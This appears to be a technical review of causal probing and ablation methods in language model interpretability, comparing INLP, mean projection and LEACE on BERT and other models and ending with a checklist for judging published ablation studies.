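Acevedo and colleagues did not test whether DeepSeek-V3 needs syntax or meaning to produce text. To test this, a researcher would have to put the edited vectors back, run the rest of the network and measure its output. It is hard to tell how much of any change in the output comes from losing the information about syntax or meaning.

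### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues gave this kind of experiment its standard form:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the property can be decoded.
2. Remove the property with INLP and run the rest of the network on the edited vectors.
3. Remove equally many random directions from the original vectors and run the network again. If this does as much harm, there is no evidence that the network uses the property.
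4. Give the true labels back, retrain the output layer and see whether performance returns. If it doesn't, the removal took something besides the property.

They tested BERT's last layer in two ways. In the unmasked version, the input includes the word BERT has to output, and BERT is right about 94% of the time. In the masked version, a marker replaces the word, and BERT predicts it correctly from the context about 57% of the time. The table shows the unmasked results. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

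| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After returning labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50 (13.22) | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 (86.09) | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
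| Start of a phrase | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 (58.51) | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT's word predictions depend on the first four properties, and that at this layer they don't depend on phrase boundaries. A probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, yet removing that information slightly improved the predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much word-prediction accuracy fell.

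### Three removal methods on BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the properties, using mean projection and LEACE as well as INLP. Accuracy on the intact, unmasked vectors was 94.12%.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 |
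| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm than INLP did. Mean projection and LEACE passed it every time. For the 45 parts of speech, INLP had passed in the original study, where it stopped after removing 585 directions instead of 765. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training the classifiers, such as their starting weights. So whether BERT seemed to use this property depended on when INLP stopped.

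The failed control for dependency labels is less informative than it seems. It removed 779 random directions, but BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates, so those directions span the whole space and removing them turns every vector into zero. BERT then gives the same answer for every word, which is right 4.67% of the time. Accuracy is also 4.67% in the masked experiments whenever the control removed more than 768 directions (820 in the original study, 900 in the replication).

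The 779 directions that INLP removed overlapped. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues estimate that removing them reduced the number of independent dimensions by 629, although such estimates are rough. The control deleted everything, so INLP could hardly have lowered accuracy more. A fairer control would remove about 629 random directions. In the original study, removing 585 random directions left 56.47% accuracy and removing 738 left 12.31%, so INLP, which left 8.74%, might well have passed. I think the result is uninformative, and a good reason not to use a method that leaves so little of the vector to compare.

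The difference between mean projection and LEACE is more useful. After either removal, a new probe predicted dependency labels with 14.33% accuracy, so both methods removed about the same amount of linear information. Yet word accuracy fell by 14.6 points with mean projection and by 7.3 with LEACE, so about half of the larger fall is probably collateral damage. LEACE also did less harm when removing the other two properties, and in the masked version. There, word accuracy after removing dependency labels was 48.20% with LEACE and 44.61% with mean projection, compared with about 56.6% after random removal. All these figures come from single runs.

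### Returning the true labels

In the last step of amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues attached 32 numbers to each ablated vector, with a different set for each label. They trained these numbers together with the output layer and left the rest of BERT unchanged. With intact vectors, the added labels and training raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means reaching roughly 97–98% rather than the original 94%.

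By this standard, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found nearly full recovery after mean projection and LEACE, with accuracy returning to between 96.58% and 96.83% for all three properties. After INLP, it returned to 96.56% for the set of 12 parts of speech, 92.23% for the set of 45, and only 87.06% for dependency labels. INLP had evidently removed other information that the labels could not replace.

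Good recovery is weaker evidence, because retraining can repair damage that has nothing to do with the labels. To add the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to change the output layer. After INLP had removed the 12 parts of speech, this change alone lowered accuracy from 72.95% to 0.49%. Most of the rise to 96.56% after retraining must therefore come from training the changed layer. Retraining the same layer with shuffled labels would show how much the true labels contribute. Elazar and colleagues also note that a network given the labels may make up for the loss of unrelated information.

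### Function words and content words

Average accuracy over all words can hide large differences between parts of speech. In the masked version, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove information about the 12 parts of speech, then measured accuracy for each one. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% for conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% for determiners, such as "the". For nouns it fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. Random removal alone lowered noun accuracy to 38.94%, so nearly half of the fall for nouns could be general damage.

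This is what one would expect if BERT uses part of speech. Knowing that the next word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun. The errors are also consistent with this. In the sentences inspected, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

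The contrast was sharper with mean projection than with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that mean projection lowered accuracy by 67.65 points for determiners, 5.13 for nouns and 0 for verbs, while INLP lowered it by 79.41, 16.24 and 9.62. But some classes seem to contain very few test words. Every figure for conjunctions is a multiple of 20%, as it would be with five test words.

### What a random control should match

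Removing the same number of random directions controls for the number of dimensions lost, but it usually removes much less of the vector. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/d of a vector's squared length, while directions that carry a property tend to contain more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction held 1.63–4.82% of the variance, depending on the representation, and random directions averaged 0.049–0.259%.

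The BERT experiments have the same imbalance. After an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine between the old and new vectors is the share of squared length that remains. For dependency labels, the average cosine after mean projection was 0.83, so about 31% of the squared length was gone. Removing the 41 random directions took away about 5%. Mean projection passed its control easily, but part of the gap may come from removing six times as much. The best-matched comparison in the study is for the 12 parts of speech, where INLP removed about 36% and its random control about 31%. Accuracy was 72.95% after INLP and 90.21% after the control, which is good evidence that it matters which directions are removed.

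A researcher can match the size of the removal directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that adds randomly chosen features until their combined contribution matches the length of the one under test. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a random removal of matched energy to check LEACE on BERT. At layer 11, removing negation shrank the distances between paired sentences by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the control. At layers 3, 6 and 9 the control slightly increased the distances, so the shrinkage did not come from the size of the removal. The result is still modest, because LEACE picks the direction that separates sentences with negation from sentences without it.

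Building a new direction from shuffled labels keeps the method of construction the same. *SteerCheck* (2026), which tests directions that researchers add to a network, does this for pairs of examples by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The paper warns that the result can still resemble the real direction. To see why, suppose that each of n differences is s + e, where s is the same for all pairs and e is independent noise. After random flips, the s part of the average is typically about |s|/√n long and the noise part about |e|/√n. Both shrink at the same rate, so using more pairs doesn't remove the resemblance. A researcher should make many such directions and check how closely they align with the real one.

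| Control | What it keeps equal | What a larger effect from the real removal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally many random directions | Number of dimensions lost | The loss of dimensions alone is not the cause |
| Random directions with equal variance | Size of the change | It matters which information goes |
| Direction built from shuffled labels | Method of construction | The labels matter |
| Another item's centroid | Everything the centroids have in common | The match between an item and its own group matters |

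One random draw is not enough for any of these comparisons. The control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a single random subspace with three training seeds, so it shows how much results vary between training runs but not between random subspaces. Random directions can also be too harsh a control when a researcher adds them instead of removing them. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) notes that adding an arbitrary direction may move the vector outside its normal range, so the paper also compares each feature with 20 others that the same model had learned.

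### Keeping only the probe's directions

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tried amnesic probing on a task where they knew which properties determine the answer. The network had to decide whether a sentence implies a copy of itself with one noun replaced. "She bought a poodle" implies "She bought a dog", but "She did not buy a poodle" does not imply "She did not buy a dog". The answer depends on whether the new noun is more general or more specific, and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as negation does.

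In a version of RoBERTa with 79.79% accuracy, removing the relation between the nouns changed accuracy by 0.06 points. Removing the effect of the context changed it by 0.09 points, and removing both changed it by 0.32. Even removing information about the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points, although the probe's accuracy for the answer fell from 78.05% to 40.56%. By the usual reasoning, such a small drop would mean that the network did not need this information to answer correctly.

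Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few directions from a highly redundant representation. They also describe the network's final classifier as linear, which cannot be right if the removal worked, because a linear classifier that still gets 78% of the answers right is a successful linear probe. The standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer, which could have used information that the linear probes missed.

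They then reversed the test and kept only the directions that INLP had found. If those directions are v₁ to vₖ, orthogonal and of length one, the network receives

x″ = (x·v₁)v₁ + … + (x·vₖ)vₖ,

which is exactly the part that amnesic probing deletes. They call this mnestic probing. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the answer, for the relation between the nouns, or for both properties together. For the context alone, it rose little faster than with random directions.

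This test shows that a few directions are enough for the classifier, while a removal tests whether it can manage without them. If the information is redundant, those directions can be enough even though the classifier can also manage without them. Accuracy must eventually return as more directions are restored, so only the speed of the rise is informative. In the random controls, three directions sometimes restored the original accuracy and sometimes did far worse.

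### Encoded but unused

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for unused information in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's representations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligns with a true-or-false probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responds to each one. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

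Removing features on both lists changed 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so it had not simply broken down. Random removal was probably a weak control, because most features in such a dictionary are inactive on any given input and removing them does nothing. The comparison between the first two groups is more convincing, but it also matches the number of features removed and not how much their removal changes the representation.

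*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a related gap in Pythia models during training. A probe could read the target property almost perfectly from the first checkpoint tested, but shifting the representation along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. This is weaker evidence that the models did not use the property, because the probe's weight vector may differ from the direction in which the network represents that property.

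A model may have used a property at an earlier layer even if it doesn't use it at the layer being tested. Elazar and colleagues found that phrase boundaries made no positive difference at BERT's last layer, but in the masked version, removing them mattered at some middle layers (5 to 7).

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can recover a property after it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues left the input word unmasked and removed part-of-speech information (12 classes) from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes at later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal. After removals in the upper layers, they scored 16.57 to 46.39 points below normal. The early vectors still contained the word itself, so later layers could probably recover its part of speech from that. When the word was masked, removal at layer 2 left later probes at 32.7–42.1% accuracy, close to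 the 31.76% from always guessing the most common class.

Networks also adjust when a researcher switches off one of their parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer could make another compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in several models, but it was imperfect and varied between components.

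Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is already present before the ablation. In each of four models, they studied one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later component responds by subtracting 3. Removing the neuron lowers the score by 7, which is less than the neuron adds directly but correctly measures how much the output depends on it. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the later directions were chosen for their links to words about truth.

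A true backup is a bigger problem. If a later unit computes max(a, b), and a and b both carry the property, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the signal. One response is to remove the direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected a direction out of all 80 layers of a model, so that later layers could not write it back. The behaviour under study fell from 21 to 9 cases out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, even though it altered the wording of most answers. This method can't show at which layers the direction matters, and it also deletes anything else that any layer stores along that direction.

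### When a fall comes from damage

Even when a drop in performance exceeds that from a good random control, it can still come from information lost along with the property. Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers failed this way, and removing random directions would not have revealed it, because random directions don't follow the correlation between the concept and the task. Jiang's networks had the reverse problem, since large removals did far more harm than random ones but often left the property decodable. In both cases, a random control can show only that the removed directions mattered.

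Performance near its floor is especially hard to interpret. When BERT gets 8.74% of words right and a constant answer would get 4.67%, almost everything has failed, and we can't use the result to tell the loss of one property from the loss of another. Results from partial removals are better evidence than the final score alone. Elazar and colleagues plotted accuracy after each round of INLP and found that it fell faster than when they removed random directions.

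### Changing a property instead of removing it

A researcher can also change a subject's grammatical number from singular to plural, rather than delete it, and see whether the network changes "is" to "are". This tests a more specific prediction than removal does, since general damage is unlikely to produce the correct alternative consistently. It also avoids giving the network a subject with no number. Canby and colleagues found such changes more reliable than removals, though they can still work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

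Most methods for changing a property rely on a probe, but HDMI, introduced in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), uses the network's own output layer. For "The key ___ on the table", HDMI moves the representation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, that direction is the output weights for "are" minus the output weights for "is". On subject–verb agreement, HDMI had a reliability (the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity) of 0.87 in Llama 3 8B and 0.89 in Pythia-70M, while AlterRep, which uses linear probes, scored 0.77 and 0.49. But on one test of sentences with a displaced phrase, HDMI scored 0.63 in Llama and a probe-based method scored 0.96.

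HDMI is a good way to control an answer but a poor test of whether the network uses a property. If d is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is", adding αd to the representation raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by α|d|², whatever the representation contains. The experiment can show that the same step also changes a probe's reading of the subject's number and leaves other properties alone. To test whether the network uses the property, the researcher has to choose the edit without reference to the answer it should produce.

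Ahmad and colleagues put removals and changes on one scale. Let a neuron have the activation a for a statement and a′ for a partner statement with the opposite truth value. Setting the neuron to v gives the dose

λ = (2v − a − a′)/(a − a′).

The dose is 1 if nothing changes, −1 if the neuron takes its partner's value, and 0 halfway between, where the difference between true and false is gone. Suppose a = 3 for the true statement and a′ = 1 for the false one. Setting the neuron to 2 removes the signal from both. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 for the true statement, which pushes it past the false statement's value, and a dose of +2 for the false one, which exaggerates the original signal. Replacing the activation with a dataset average removes the signal only if the average is halfway between the two values. An experiment described as a removal may therefore have reversed the property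 in some inputs and strengthened it in others.

Testing several doses would help show whether the effect comes from damage. If the output changes steadily from one value of the property to the other, and the result of the removal falls in between, damage is a much less plausible explanation.

### A checklist for published ablations

1. The direction captures the property: it comes from class means or LEACE, not raw probe weights, and from a sample balanced for likely confounds.
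2. The compared items stayed out of it: no item, neighbour or near-copy that the researchers later compare or test helped to build the direction.
3. The operation added nothing: the code edits the same vector that the probe read, and the result holds with both zero and average replacement.
4. None of the property remains: the paper gives a new probe's accuracy next to the fall in performance, and checks later layers if it reports no fall.
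5. Nothing else went with it: fixed probes for the most likely casualties still work, and performance returns with the true labels but not with shuffled ones.
6. The fall exceeds a random one: the paper reports many random removals of equal size as well as equal number, and performance stays well above its floor.
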